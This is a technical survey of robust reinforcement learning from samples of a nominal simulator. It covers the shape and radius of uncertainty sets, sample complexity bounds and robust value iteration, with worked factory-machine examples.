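# Learning robust policies from samples of a nominal simulator: methods, sample sizes and the effect of the uncertainty radius

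## The setting: samples from one simulator, performance judged over many models

Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn decision rules that work well when the system they run on may differ from the one they were trained on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for a rule that collects as much reward as possible over time, often by practising in a simulator. In the robust version, the algorithm still learns from a simulator, but the rule must do well in every system close enough to that simulator, including the least favourable one. A central question is how many simulator samples the algorithm needs to find such a rule.

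Engineers often train in simulation and transfer the result to real equipment, because training on the equipment itself is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) gives the example of a mobile robot whose real friction, mass, sensor noise and action delays differ from the simulator's settings. A rule tuned to the simulator can then perform much worse on the robot than in simulation.

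### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work uses a Markov decision process with S states and A actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the process then moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each state.

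Since the process never stops, the rewards need weights. A discount factor gamma, at least 0 and below 1, gives a reward t steps ahead the weight gamma^t. The value function of a policy lists, for each starting state, the expected sum of these weighted rewards. No value can exceed 1/(1 - gamma), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter: 10 for gamma = 0.9 and 100 for gamma = 0.99. (Long-run average reward is an alternative criterion without discounting, and it has difficulties of its own.)

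Take a factory machine with two states, working and scrapped. Each day the operator either runs it all day or stops for maintenance. A full day earns 1 and carries a 0.2 chance that the machine fails for good. A day with maintenance earns 0.7 and carries a 0.1 chance. A scrapped machine earns nothing. With gamma = 0.9, the value V of a working machine under "always maintain" satisfies

V = 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V,

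because the operator collects 0.7 today and, with probability 0.9, still has a working machine tomorrow. The solution is 0.7/0.19, or 3.68. "Always run" gives 1/0.28, or 3.57, so maintenance is slightly better.

This is a small case of the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value in every state at once:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + gamma × (expected V at the next state) ].

Maintaining the machine reduces today's reward by 0.3 and the chance of losing tomorrow's value by 0.1. It is therefore worthwhile only if 0.1 × 0.9 × V exceeds 0.3, which means a working machine's value V must exceed 3.33. To solve the equation in general, an algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. From V = 0, the estimate rises to 1, then 1.72, then 2.24, and on towards 3.68. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most gamma. This procedure is called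 value iteration, and solving such problems through a one-step equation is called dynamic programming.

### From one model to a set of models

The simulator's transition probabilities are the nominal model, P0. The learner does not know P0 but can sample from it through a generative model, which returns an independent next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Usually, the learner draws N samples for each of the SA state-action pairs, or NSA in total.

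Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, contrast access to a generative model with two more restrictive settings. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed in advance, and some state-action pairs may hardly appear in it. In online learning, the algorithm gathers data only by acting, so it must spend time exploring and has difficulty learning about states that are hard to reach. For example, if its machine breaks on the first day, it can't collect more data about working machines until it gets a new one. A generative model removes both obstacles, so the number of samples needed depends only on the decision problem itself. Theorists usually begin with this setting for that reason. The results are therefore a best case for anyone who has only logs or a live system.

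The uncertainty set consists of all transition models within a chosen distance of P0, and its radius is sigma. Different distances give sets of different shapes. The robust value of a policy from a given state is the lowest value the policy gets there over all models in the set:

robust value(s) = min over P in the set of [ value of the policy from s under P ].

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, state the learning goal as most of the field does. The learner must use the NSA samples to produce an epsilon-optimal policy, meaning one whose robust value is within epsilon of the best achievable robust value from every starting state. The sample complexity is the total number of samples needed to do this with high probability.

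Suppose the machine's real daily failure probability may differ from the simulator's by up to 0.1 under either action. The worst model in the set adds 0.1 to both. (The set also contains models in which a scrapped machine sometimes comes back to life, but these only help the operator, so they never determine the worst case.)

| Policy | Reward per day | Failure probability in simulator | Value in simulator | Worst failure probability | Robust value |
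|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 1 | 0.2 | 3.57 | 0.3 | 2.70 |
| Always maintain | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3.68 | 0.2 | 2.50 |

The ranking has reversed. In the worst case a working machine is worth at most 2.70, below the 3.33 at which maintenance becomes worthwhile, so the robust operator runs it hard. A robust policy need not be cautious in the everyday sense. It maximizes the worst-case value over a particular set of models, so changing the set can change the policy.

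The operator who trusts the simulator loses only 0.20 here. Panaganti and Kalathil proved that the loss can be far larger. They constructed a problem with two models in the uncertainty set, in which the best policy for the nominal model has a robust value lower than the optimum by a constant times 1/(1 - gamma). All values lie between 0 and 1/(1 - gamma), so no policy could do worse by more than a constant factor. The proof doesn't show that such losses are typical, but their experiments also found losses from trusting the simulator. In one, a gambler bets on coin flips until reaching 100 dollars or going broke. They trained policies on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, then lowered that probability and played 1,000 games at each setting. The non-robust policy's win rate fell steeply, and the robust policy did consistently better.

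### Two kinds of error

A policy learned from simulator samples can disappoint for two unrelated reasons.

Sampling error arises because the learner estimates probabilities from observed frequencies. With 100 samples of the maintained machine, the estimate of its 0.1 failure probability has a standard error of 0.03. An estimate of 0.13 would give a value of 3.23 instead of 3.68. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is 0.003, and an error of that size changes the value by about 0.05.

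The model gap is the difference between the simulator and the real environment. If the real machine fails with probability 0.2 under maintenance, its value is 2.50, but a million more simulator samples would only give a more precise estimate of the simulator's own probability, 0.1. The radius sigma allows for this gap. It has to come from knowledge outside the simulator, and it stays fixed as N grows.

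Uncertainty sets are also used to account for sampling error. A statistician with samples from the real system may draw a set around the estimated model that is just wide enough to contain the true model with, say, 95 per cent probability. The optimal robust value over that set is then a lower bound on the robust policy's true performance with at least the same probability, which Grand-Clément (2026) sets as an exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Such a set can shrink as data accumulate, whereas the set in the simulator setting would remain even if the learner knew P0 exactly.

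Sampling error still matters in the robust problem, because the learner can only build its set around an estimate of P0. Panaganti and Kalathil bound the learned policy's shortfall by a sum of three terms:

- the difference between the best robust value over the true set and the best robust value over the estimated set;
- the amount by which the computed policy falls short of the best policy for the estimated set;
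- the difference between the computed policy's robust values over the estimated and the true set.

The middle term shrinks geometrically with the number of iterations, so more computation can make it negligible. Only more samples reduce the other terms. These are harder to control than in ordinary learning, because a worst-case expectation is a nonlinear function of the estimated probabilities. The estimated worst case, averaged over possible datasets, therefore generally differs from the true one, so the standard inequalities for averages do not apply directly.

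This sum does not include the distance between P0 and the deployed system. A sample complexity bound therefore applies to the robust value over the chosen set, and it guarantees the policy's performance in deployment only if the deployed system lies inside that set.

### Why rectangular sets make the problem solvable

The worst case is the model an adversary would pick from the set after seeing the policy. Whether that model can be computed depends on how the set links the transitions of different states and actions.

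With no restriction on the uncertainty set, the problem is intractable even when the learner has nothing to decide. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, in which every state has a single action and only one state pays a reward. The adversary minimizes the return by keeping the process away from that state for as long as possible. The set requires the probabilities of moving into each state, summed over all origins, to equal one, which links every state to every other. The adversary can hold the return down to 1/(1 - gamma^S) exactly when the graph of allowed moves contains a tour that passes through every state once. Deciding whether a graph has such a tour is NP-hard, and no efficient general method is known, so evaluating a single policy is NP-hard too.

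Policies can also become more complicated. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which the process returns to the start. The adversary chooses which action leads to which state, and this choice stays fixed. With gamma = 0.9, the best policy without memory picks each action with equal probability at every visit and has a robust value of 2.37. A policy with memory picks at random only the first time, observes which state follows, and chooses the correct action from then on, for a robust value of 4.29. The best action here depends on history, which is never necessary in a Markov decision process with a known model.

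(s,a)-rectangularity rules out both problems. It means that the adversary chooses the next-state distribution separately for each state-action pair, with no constraint across pairs, so the uncertainty set is a product of smaller sets, one per pair. Given any list V of next-state values, the adversary can minimise the expected value of V separately for each pair, and the resulting distributions always form a model in the set. Without the product structure, they may not. For example, if the transitions in two states depend on the same unknown number p, and the worst p is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, then minimising state by state produces a combination that matches no model in the set.

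With a rectangular set the worst case therefore moves inside the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + gamma × (lowest expected V at the next state, over the distributions allowed for s and a) ].

Applying the right-hand side once is called a robust backup. As in ordinary value iteration, each backup brings any two lists of values closer together. If the lists differ by at most d in every state, each expectation differs by at most d, so the lowest expectations do too, and discounting reduces the difference to at most gamma × d. Repeated backups therefore converge to a unique solution, which is the best achievable robust value. For the machine, the equation is V = max(1 + 0.63V, 0.7 + 0.72V), and its solution is the 2.70 in the table.

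Markov decision processes with uncertain transitions have been studied since at least 1973. The dynamic programming theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar published *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui published *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) summarises those results for uncertainty sets that are (s,a)-rectangular and compact (closed and bounded). For these sets, a fixed-point equation gives the worst-case value of any policy that ignores history, and some optimal policy is both deterministic and independent of history. In 2013, Wiesemann and colleagues extended the theory to s-rectangular sets, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but may have to share a budget across that state's actions.

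Requiring rectangularity can make the robust value more pessimistic. In the example with the good and bad states, the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains both original models also contains one in which both actions lead to the bad state. The robust value drops to zero, although the modeller never considered such a model possible. Few less pessimistic alternatives are compatible with dynamic programming. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are the only ones that work with dynamic programming for all reward functions. Some other sets work when rewards do not depend on the next state, but in those cases some rectangular set gives every policy the same worst-case value. A modeller who wants to keep the dependencies between states has to give up the Bellman equation or accept approximations.

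### The benchmark: ordinary learning

To judge what robustness costs in samples, one needs the cost of learning without it. For a learner that wants a policy within epsilon of the best in the nominal model itself, the sample complexity is, up to constants and logarithms,

S A / ((1 - gamma)^3 epsilon^2).

The factor SA counts the state-action pairs, each of which needs its own samples. A full table of transition probabilities has S × S × A entries, but the number of samples grows only in proportion to S, so a learner can find a good policy from far too few samples to estimate the table accurately. The factor 1/epsilon^2 is usual when estimating averages, and it means that halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples.

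The number of samples needed grows with the cube of the effective horizon, 1/(1 - gamma), although a cruder argument gives the fourth power. Next-state values can be as large as 1/(1 - gamma), so an average over N samples may be off by about 1/((1 - gamma) × √N). That error recurs at every step and accumulates over the horizon, which multiplies it by another 1/(1 - gamma). Setting the result equal to epsilon gives N of order 1/((1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^2). Chen and colleagues show that the extra power comes from assuming that next-state values vary as much as possible at every step, when the total variance a trajectory can accumulate is limited. Accounting for that limit reduces the exponent to three. Even so, moving from gamma = 0.9 to gamma = 0.99 multiplies the number of samples needed by 1,000.

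No algorithm can improve on this rate for every problem, as an example with two machines shows. Each machine earns 1 a day while it works, and its value is 1/(1 - gamma p), where p is the daily chance of survival. With gamma = 0.9, survival chances of 0.9630 and 0.9674 give values of 7.50 and 7.73. To estimate the value to within 0.1, a learner has to distinguish these survival chances, which differ by less than half a percentage point, and that takes on the order of 2,000 samples. In the general version, failures have probability of order 1 - gamma, the two survival chances differ by about (1 - gamma)^2 × epsilon, and the number of samples needed to distinguish them grows as 1/((1 - gamma)^3 epsilon^2). This formula gives 100,000 samples per state-action pair in the example, so it is useful for predicting how the requirement scales but is a poor guide to the absolute count.

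Azar, Munos and Kappen proved this lower bound in 2013, together with an upper bound that matched it only once the total number of samples reached about S^2 A / (1 - gamma)^2. In 2020, Li and colleagues matched the lower bound for every meaningful epsilon with an algorithm that adds a small random perturbation to the rewards, and Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that the perturbation is unnecessary. The method that attains the bound estimates P0 by sample frequencies and solves the estimated problem as if it were exact. This rate is therefore minimax-optimal for ordinary learning from a generative model, meaning that the upper bound matches, up to constants and logarithms, a lower bound that no algorithm can beat on the hardest problems. Shi and colleagues found that replacing the nominal value with the robust value can raise or lower the number of samples required, depending on both the shape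 and the radius of the uncertainty set.

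## Choosing the shape and radius of the uncertainty set

Before computing a robust policy, a modeller has to decide which transition models to guard against by choosing a distance and a radius. The distance determines the shape of the uncertainty set, and so the kinds of simulator error the policy can withstand, and the radius determines how much of that error. Both affect the number of samples needed, but a set that needs few samples is no use if it leaves out the system on which the policy will run.

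### The common distances

For a single state-action pair, let p be the simulator's next-state distribution and q an alternative. An (s,a)-rectangular set contains every model whose q is within sigma of p at every pair. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study four distances:

- **Total variation (TV)** is 1/2 × the sum over s' of |q(s') - p(s')|, the amount of probability that has to move to turn p into q. The adversary may take up to sigma of probability from any next states and give it to any others.
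- **Chi-square** is the sum over s' of (q(s') - p(s'))^2 / p(s'), the average squared relative change in the simulator's probabilities. The adversary may rescale those probabilities, at a cost that rises steeply for large relative changes.
- **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** is the sum over s' of q(s') × log(q(s')/p(s')), with natural logarithms. The adversary again rescales probabilities, but large relative increases cost less than under chi-square.
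- **Wasserstein distance** is the lowest cost of rearranging p into q, where moving probability costs the amount moved times the distance travelled. The adversary may move a lot of probability to nearby states or a little to distant ones. The modeller must first define a distance between states.

R-contamination works differently. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) adapted it from Huber's contamination model in robust statistics. The set contains every distribution of the form

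q = (1 - R) × p + R × (any distribution),

so at each step the simulator is right with probability 1 - R, and otherwise the adversary picks the next state.

Conventions differ between papers, so a radius must be read together with the formula for its distance. Some papers omit the factor 1/2 from the TV distance and use the sum of absolute differences, the L1 distance, so an L1 radius of 0.2 is a TV radius of 0.1. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) uses a family of divergences whose member for k = 2 is half the chi-square. It also takes a root in the Wasserstein distance that Xu and colleagues leave out, so for order two, a radius of 0.1 in Lu, Chen and Si is a radius of 0.01 in Xu and colleagues.

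### One distribution under each distance

Suppose that in the simulator, after a day's work, a machine is good with probability 0.8, worn with probability 0.2 and never broken, so p = (0.8, 0.2, 0). For the Wasserstein distance, suppose good and worn are one unit apart, worn and broken are one unit apart, and good and broken are two units apart. The table gives the distance from p to five alternative distributions. Its last column gives the smallest R for which the contamination set contains each alternative.

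| Good, worn, broken | TV | Chi-square | KL | Wasserstein (order one) | Smallest R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | infinite | infinite | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1 | infinite | infinite | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 0.72, 0.18, 0.1 | 0.1 | infinite | infinite | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.61 | 0.8 | 1 |

At radius 0.1, the TV ball contains the first four alternatives, the Wasserstein ball contains the first two, and the chi-square and KL balls contain only the first. The contamination set with R = 0.1 contains only the fourth.

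These differences matter for the policy because the adversary moves probability away from states that have high value under that policy. Let a good machine be worth 10 and a broken one 0, and consider two possible values for a worn machine. The next table gives the lowest expected next-day value the adversary can reach.

| Set, radius 0.1 | Worn machine worth 5 | Worn machine worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
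| Simulator only | 9.00 | 9.80 |
| TV | 8.00 | 8.80 |
| R-contamination | 8.10 | 8.82 |
| Wasserstein | 8.50 | 8.90 |
| Chi-square | 8.37 | 9.67 |
| KL | 8.02 | 9.60 |

When a worn machine is worth 5, the TV and KL sets look almost equally severe. When it is worth 9, the TV adversary still breaks the machine one day in ten, which lowers the value by 1.0, while the KL adversary can only cause more wear, which now has little effect.

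### Whether the adversary can add transitions

The infinite entries show the main difference between the sets. KL and chi-square adversaries can only reweight next states in the support of p, meaning those with positive probability under p, while TV, Wasserstein and R-contamination adversaries can also reach states outside it.

Increasing the radius does not remove this limit. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) shows that once a KL radius reaches log(1/p-min), where p-min is the smallest non-zero transition probability in P0, the adversary can choose the worst next state in the support with certainty, so any further increase has no effect. In the example this happens at log 5, or 1.61, where the machine always ends the day worn but still never breaks.

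The choice therefore depends on why a transition has zero probability. Some transitions are impossible, such as a robot crossing a room in one time step. A TV adversary can still move the robot across the room with probability sigma at every step, and a policy that guards against this is needlessly cautious. Other transitions are possible but missing from the simulator, such as a failure that the programmer never thought of, and a KL set doesn't protect against those. A transition can also be missing from the samples by chance. A next state with probability 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, and a KL ball around the estimated distribution then excludes it.

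Modellers can also choose an intermediate set. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) uses a TV ball but forbids any next state outside the simulator's support. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that ordinary contamination sets do not reflect practical discrepancies, and allows contamination only towards neighbouring states. A Wasserstein ball has a similar effect, because moving probability to a more distant state uses up more of the radius. None of these sets can include a state that is missing from the simulator's state space.

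R-contamination suits systems that suffer occasional arbitrary shocks. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for random perturbations and adversarial attacks, and cites its simplicity as an advantage. But the adversary's best move is to send the process to the lowest-valued state, whatever the learner does. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) points out that the resulting penalty is the same for every policy. The robust policy is therefore the one that is optimal in the simulator with discount factor gamma × (1 - R), so contamination affects the choice of actions only by making the learner more short-sighted.

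### Comparing radii

Two inequalities relate the distances. Pinsker's inequality, which *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) uses to compare two candidate environments, is

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

The other follows from the definitions. KL is the average of log(q/p) under q, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of q/p, and that average equals 1 + chi-square. Hence

KL ≤ log(1 + chi-square).

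A chi-square ball of radius 0.1 therefore lies inside a KL ball of radius 0.095, which lies inside a TV ball of radius 0.22. A policy's robust value over a larger ball is a lower bound, possibly a loose one, on its robust value over a smaller ball inside it. The inclusions do not reverse. For example, if p assigns zero probability to some outcome, every TV ball with a positive radius contains models at infinite KL distance.

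Uncertainty sets of equal radius can't be ranked by severity either, because the ranking depends on how rare the bad outcome is. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise a failure probability of 0.2 to 0.30 under TV, 0.33 under chi-square and 0.40 under KL, so TV is the mildest of the three. If the simulator's failure probability is 0.001, the limits are 0.101 under TV, 0.011 under chi-square and 0.037 under KL, so TV is by far the harshest.

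### What a radius means in deployment

A TV radius of sigma means that, for any set of next states, the real probability differs from the simulated one by at most sigma. Equivalently, the two systems can be run side by side so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 - sigma. A Wasserstein radius limits how far the real next state is displaced on average from the simulated one, in the modeller's units of distance. R is the chance of a shock at each step.

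A KL radius is harder to picture, but it describes how quickly real data would show that the simulator is wrong. On average, each real transition increases the log-likelihood ratio of the true distribution to the simulator's by the KL divergence between them. At a divergence of 0.1, about 30 transitions from one state-action pair give a likelihood ratio of roughly 20 to 1 in favour of the true distribution.

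The adversary can use the full radius at every step, so the effect of a small radius accumulates over time. A machine that never fails and earns 1 a day is worth 100 with gamma = 0.99. A TV radius of 0.01 lets the adversary break it with probability 0.01 each day, which cuts its value to about 50. A modeller should therefore compare a TV radius with 1 - gamma rather than with 1.

### What evidence can set it

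Simulator samples cannot measure the model gap, so the evidence for a radius has to come from elsewhere. This is easy to overlook because a large literature does compute radii from sample counts, to allow for sampling error. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, give the usual formula for a set that contains the true model with probability at least 1 - delta, after n observed transitions from each state-action pair:

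L1 radius = √( (2/n) × log(S A 2^S / delta) ).

With ten states, two actions and 95 per cent confidence, 100 observations per state-action pair give an L1 radius of 0.51, or a TV radius of 0.25. With 10,000 observations per pair, the TV radius is 0.025. An uncertainty set built this way covers the deployed system only if the observations come from that system.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that if the season changes, a supplier fails or the data come from a simulator, the radius has to represent a structural error, which the sample size N does not determine. Ramani (2026) quantifies this in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* with a bound on the loss from deploying a policy learned under the wrong distribution of random disturbances. One term of the bound depends on the radius and vanishes if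 the radius shrinks as N grows. The other is proportional to the distance between the sampled and the real distribution, so it does not depend on N and is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Measuring the simulator's error gives the most direct evidence for choosing the radius. An engineer can repeat an action in the same state on the real system, compare the observed frequencies with the simulator's, and set the TV radius to the observed discrepancy plus a margin for sampling error in the real data. By the formula above, a small margin requires many real transitions. In the ten-state example, 100 real transitions per state-action pair would require a radius of at least 0.25 even if the simulator were perfect.

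Experts can often bound a physical parameter instead, and sometimes that bound is easy to convert into a radius. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* uses a planner's model and a test environment that differ in the probability that a move slips, and sets the radius so that the uncertainty set contains the test environment. Li and colleagues warn that other bounds are hard to convert, and give the example of customer demand that follows a Poisson distribution. Suppose an expert knows that the simulated arrival rate is too low by at most 1. An error of 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 if the simulated rate is 100, 0.39 if it is 1, and 3.7 if it is 0.01. A single KL radius therefore can't represent the expert's knowledge across products with different demand.

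They build the set from several simulators, for example one each for low, normal and peak demand, and include the mixtures of their transition distributions. The spread among the simulators determines the size of the set, so nobody has to choose a radius. The method needs samples from every simulator, and it does not guarantee robustness to an error that all the simulators share.

The radius can also be chosen from observed outcomes. The more developed procedures for this come from distributionally robust optimisation, which applies the same worst-case idea outside reinforcement learning. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a grid of radii and checks how often the worst-case cost bounds the actual cost on held-out data. If no radius on the grid reaches the target frequency, the procedure keeps doubling the largest one.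 It does not use a maximum radius that shrinks with the sample size, because that would rule out persistent model error. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius near a high quantile of past forecast errors, with one penalty to stop it growing without limit and another to stop it collapsing. Both methods need outcomes from the environment where the decision will apply, which someone with only a simulator does not have.

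The theorems on sample size take sigma as given. Ramani notes that work on robust reinforcement learning treats the radius as fixed and known, and only the centre of the set as unknown. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues takes the radius as an input, and Shi and colleagues remark that the set is often "hand-picked". *Learning When to Stop* (2026) objects that committing to a set in advance implicitly assumes knowledge of the shift between training and deployment, which fairly describes what the theorems require.

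### Small or large, and the charge of conservatism

A large radius can be needed because the guarantee covers only models inside the set. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested radii from 1 to 50, on the method's own scale, for a simulated hopping robot with three levels of added noise. A small radius was enough at the lowest noise level, but at the highest, a radius of 1 performed poorly and radii of 20 or 50 restored performance. Because the best radius grew with the mismatch, finding it required knowing how large the mismatch was.

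The argument for a small radius is that, as the set grows, the learner's actions eventually stop affecting the worst-case next state. At a TV radius of 1, the adversary can send the process to the worst state whatever the learner does, so the best policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward. Some theoretical guarantees also require a small radius. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and Si (2025) prove their guarantee for KL sets only when the radius is sufficiently small.

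Critics also say that robust policies give up too much ordinary performance. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, call the solutions from existing sets "impractically conservative", and Russel, Behzadian and Petrik regard this as the main challenge in using robust models. Part of the problem is that rectangularity can make policies more pessimistic. In an epidemic-control example from *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (2019), the decision-maker orders inspections at lower levels of suspicion as the set's radius grows. Whether this is excessive depends on the cost of an inspection and the harm from a missed epidemic.

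A low guaranteed return may often be due more to the shape of the uncertainty set than to its size. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik weighted the set so that changing the probabilities of states with unusually high or low values uses up more of the radius, while keeping the same 95 per cent confidence. They tested this on RiverSwim, a small problem in which a swimmer works against a current to reach a large reward. With an L1 set based on a Bayesian prior, weighting raised the guaranteed return from 2,278 to 21,591. Three standard unweighted sets each gave a guarantee of exactly 490, which suggests that they were too large to limit the adversary at all. However, these sets protect against sampling error, and the result may not carry over to simulator error, because a simulator isn't necessarily most accurate about the states that matter most to the policy.

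Russel and Petrik reduced conservatism by using prior knowledge and by dropping the requirement that the uncertainty set contain the true model with high probability. The set only has to give a valid lower bound on the return, and a smaller set can do that.

Robustness can also improve ordinary performance. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025), increasing the radius up to a best value consistently reduced the actual long-run cost of controllers learned from different datasets. The authors attribute this to protection against distribution shift during evaluation.

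*Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) describes models that replace the hard boundary of the uncertainty set with a penalty. The adversary may choose any transition distribution, but the penalty grows with that distribution's distance from the simulator's. The modeller then has to choose the size of the penalty instead of the radius.

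When the evidence leaves a range of plausible radii, the modeller can compute the robust policy for several of them from the same samples and see where it changes. For the machine in the previous section, which fails with probability 0.2 when run all day and 0.1 when maintained, the robust policy switches from maintaining to running at a TV radius of 0.022. An operator unsure whether the right radius is 0.05 or 0.15 need not decide, because both give the same policy, but radii of 0.01 and 0.1 give different ones. Compared with maintaining the machine, running it loses 0.11 if the simulator is right and gains 0.20 if both failure probabilities are 0.1 higher than simulated.

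## Computing a robust policy from the samples

The usual way to compute a robust policy from simulator samples is the plug-in method. It estimates P0 by sample frequencies, builds the uncertainty set around this estimate using the distance and radius the modeller has already chosen, and solves the resulting robust problem.

### The plug-in method

For every state-action pair, the method keeps a number Q(s,a) that estimates the robust value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It needs the rewards, gamma and sigma as inputs.

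1. Draw N next states from the generative model for each of the SA state-action pairs.
2. For each pair, estimate the probability of each next state by the fraction of the N samples that landed there.
3. Set Q(s,a) = 0 for every pair.
4. Set V(s) to the largest Q(s,a) over the actions in s. Then replace every Q(s,a) by r(s,a) + gamma × (the lowest expected V over all distributions within sigma of the estimated one).
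5. Repeat step 4 for T rounds, then return the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) in each state.

Steps 3 to 5 are value iteration with robust backups in place of ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues call this distributionally robust value iteration, and Panaganti and Kalathil analyse the same procedure under the name "robust empirical value iteration". The learner uses the simulator only in step 1, and every round of value iteration reuses the same estimated probabilities.

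For the factory machine, suppose that 100 samples of each action show 23 failures when the machine runs all day and 12 when the operator maintains it. With a total variation (TV) radius of 0.1, the worst failure probabilities are 0.33 and 0.22, so step 4 becomes

V = max(1 + 0.603V, 0.7 + 0.702V).

Starting from 0, V rises to 1, then 1.60, then 1.97, and converges to 2.52. The greedy policy is to run the machine every day. This is also the best robust policy for the true P0, although the learner's estimate of the robust value is 0.18 below the correct 2.70.

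### Replacing a search over distributions by a search over one number

The worst distribution is obvious in the machine example, but in general step 4 requires minimising an expected value over a ball of probability distributions, each with S entries. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions requires 10,000 of these minimisations per round, each with 1,000 unknowns.

Convex duality reduces each of them to a maximisation over a single number. In the formulas below, E and Var are the mean and variance under the distribution at the centre of the ball, and min(V, alpha) is the list V of next-state values with every entry above alpha replaced by alpha. Alpha ranges from the lowest to the highest entry of V, and lambda ranges over the positive numbers.

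- **TV:** the maximum over alpha of E[min(V, alpha)] - sigma × (alpha - min V).
- **Chi-square:** the maximum over alpha of E[min(V, alpha)] - √(sigma × Var(min(V, alpha))).
- **KL:** the maximum over lambda of -lambda × log E[exp(-V/lambda)] - lambda × sigma.

Shi and colleagues take the first two from Iyengar's 2005 paper, and Wang and colleagues use the third for their KL sets. In all three, every value of alpha or lambda gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the best value makes the bound exact.

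For TV, capping V at alpha can only lower its expected value under any distribution q in the ball. The capped values lie in a range of width alpha - min V, so moving at most sigma of probability changes their mean by at most sigma times that width. The formula therefore gives a valid lower bound for every alpha. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) sets out the adversary's best move step by step. The adversary takes probability from the highest-valued next state, then from the second highest, and so on until it has taken sigma in total, and puts all of it on the lowest-valued state. If alpha is the value of the last state it took from, the bound equals the resulting expected value and is therefore exact.

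For chi-square, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that a change of size sigma can lower a mean by at most √(sigma × variance). The change that achieves this lowers each state's probability in proportion to how far its value lies above the mean. With a large radius, this would make the probabilities of the highest-value states negative. Capping values at alpha prevents this, and any state whose value is above the optimal cap has probability zero in the worst case.

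For KL, lambda is a penalty per unit of divergence from the center of the ball. Suppose an adversary may choose any distribution to minimize the expected value plus this penalty. The minimum is -lambda × log E[exp(-V/lambda)], which the adversary reaches by multiplying each of the center's probabilities by exp(-V/lambda) and rescaling them to sum to one. Inside the ball the penalty is at most lambda × sigma, so subtracting that amount from the minimum gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected value. At the lambda that maximizes the bound, the adversary's choice has divergence exactly sigma and the bound is exact. If the radius is so large that the adversary can make the worst next state in the support certain, the best lambda falls to zero.

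R-contamination needs no search at all. Its worst case is (1 - R) × E[V] + R × min V.

### One backup in full

Suppose an action can lead to three next states worth 10, 6 and 0, with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The mean is 5 + 2.4 + 0 = 7.4. Let the radius be 0.2 for each distance.

The lowest value is 0, so for TV the learner maximises E[min(V, alpha)] - 0.2 × alpha. When alpha is at most 6, the first term is 0.9 × alpha and the whole expression is 0.7 × alpha. Between 6 and 10, the expression is 2.4 + 0.3 × alpha. It is largest at alpha = 10, where it equals 5.4. The adversary gets the same answer by moving 0.2 of probability from the best state to the worst, which leaves probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and a mean of 3 + 2.4 = 5.4.

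For chi-square, the best cap is again 10, which leaves V unchanged. The variance of V is 64.4 - 7.4^2 = 9.64, so the worst case is 7.4 - √(0.2 × 9.64) ≈ 6.01. The cap would start to matter at a radius of about 1.43, where the probability of the best state reaches zero.

For KL, the expression is 4.68 at lambda = 3, 5.22 at lambda = 5 and 4.86 at lambda = 10. It peaks at 5.25, near lambda = 5.76.

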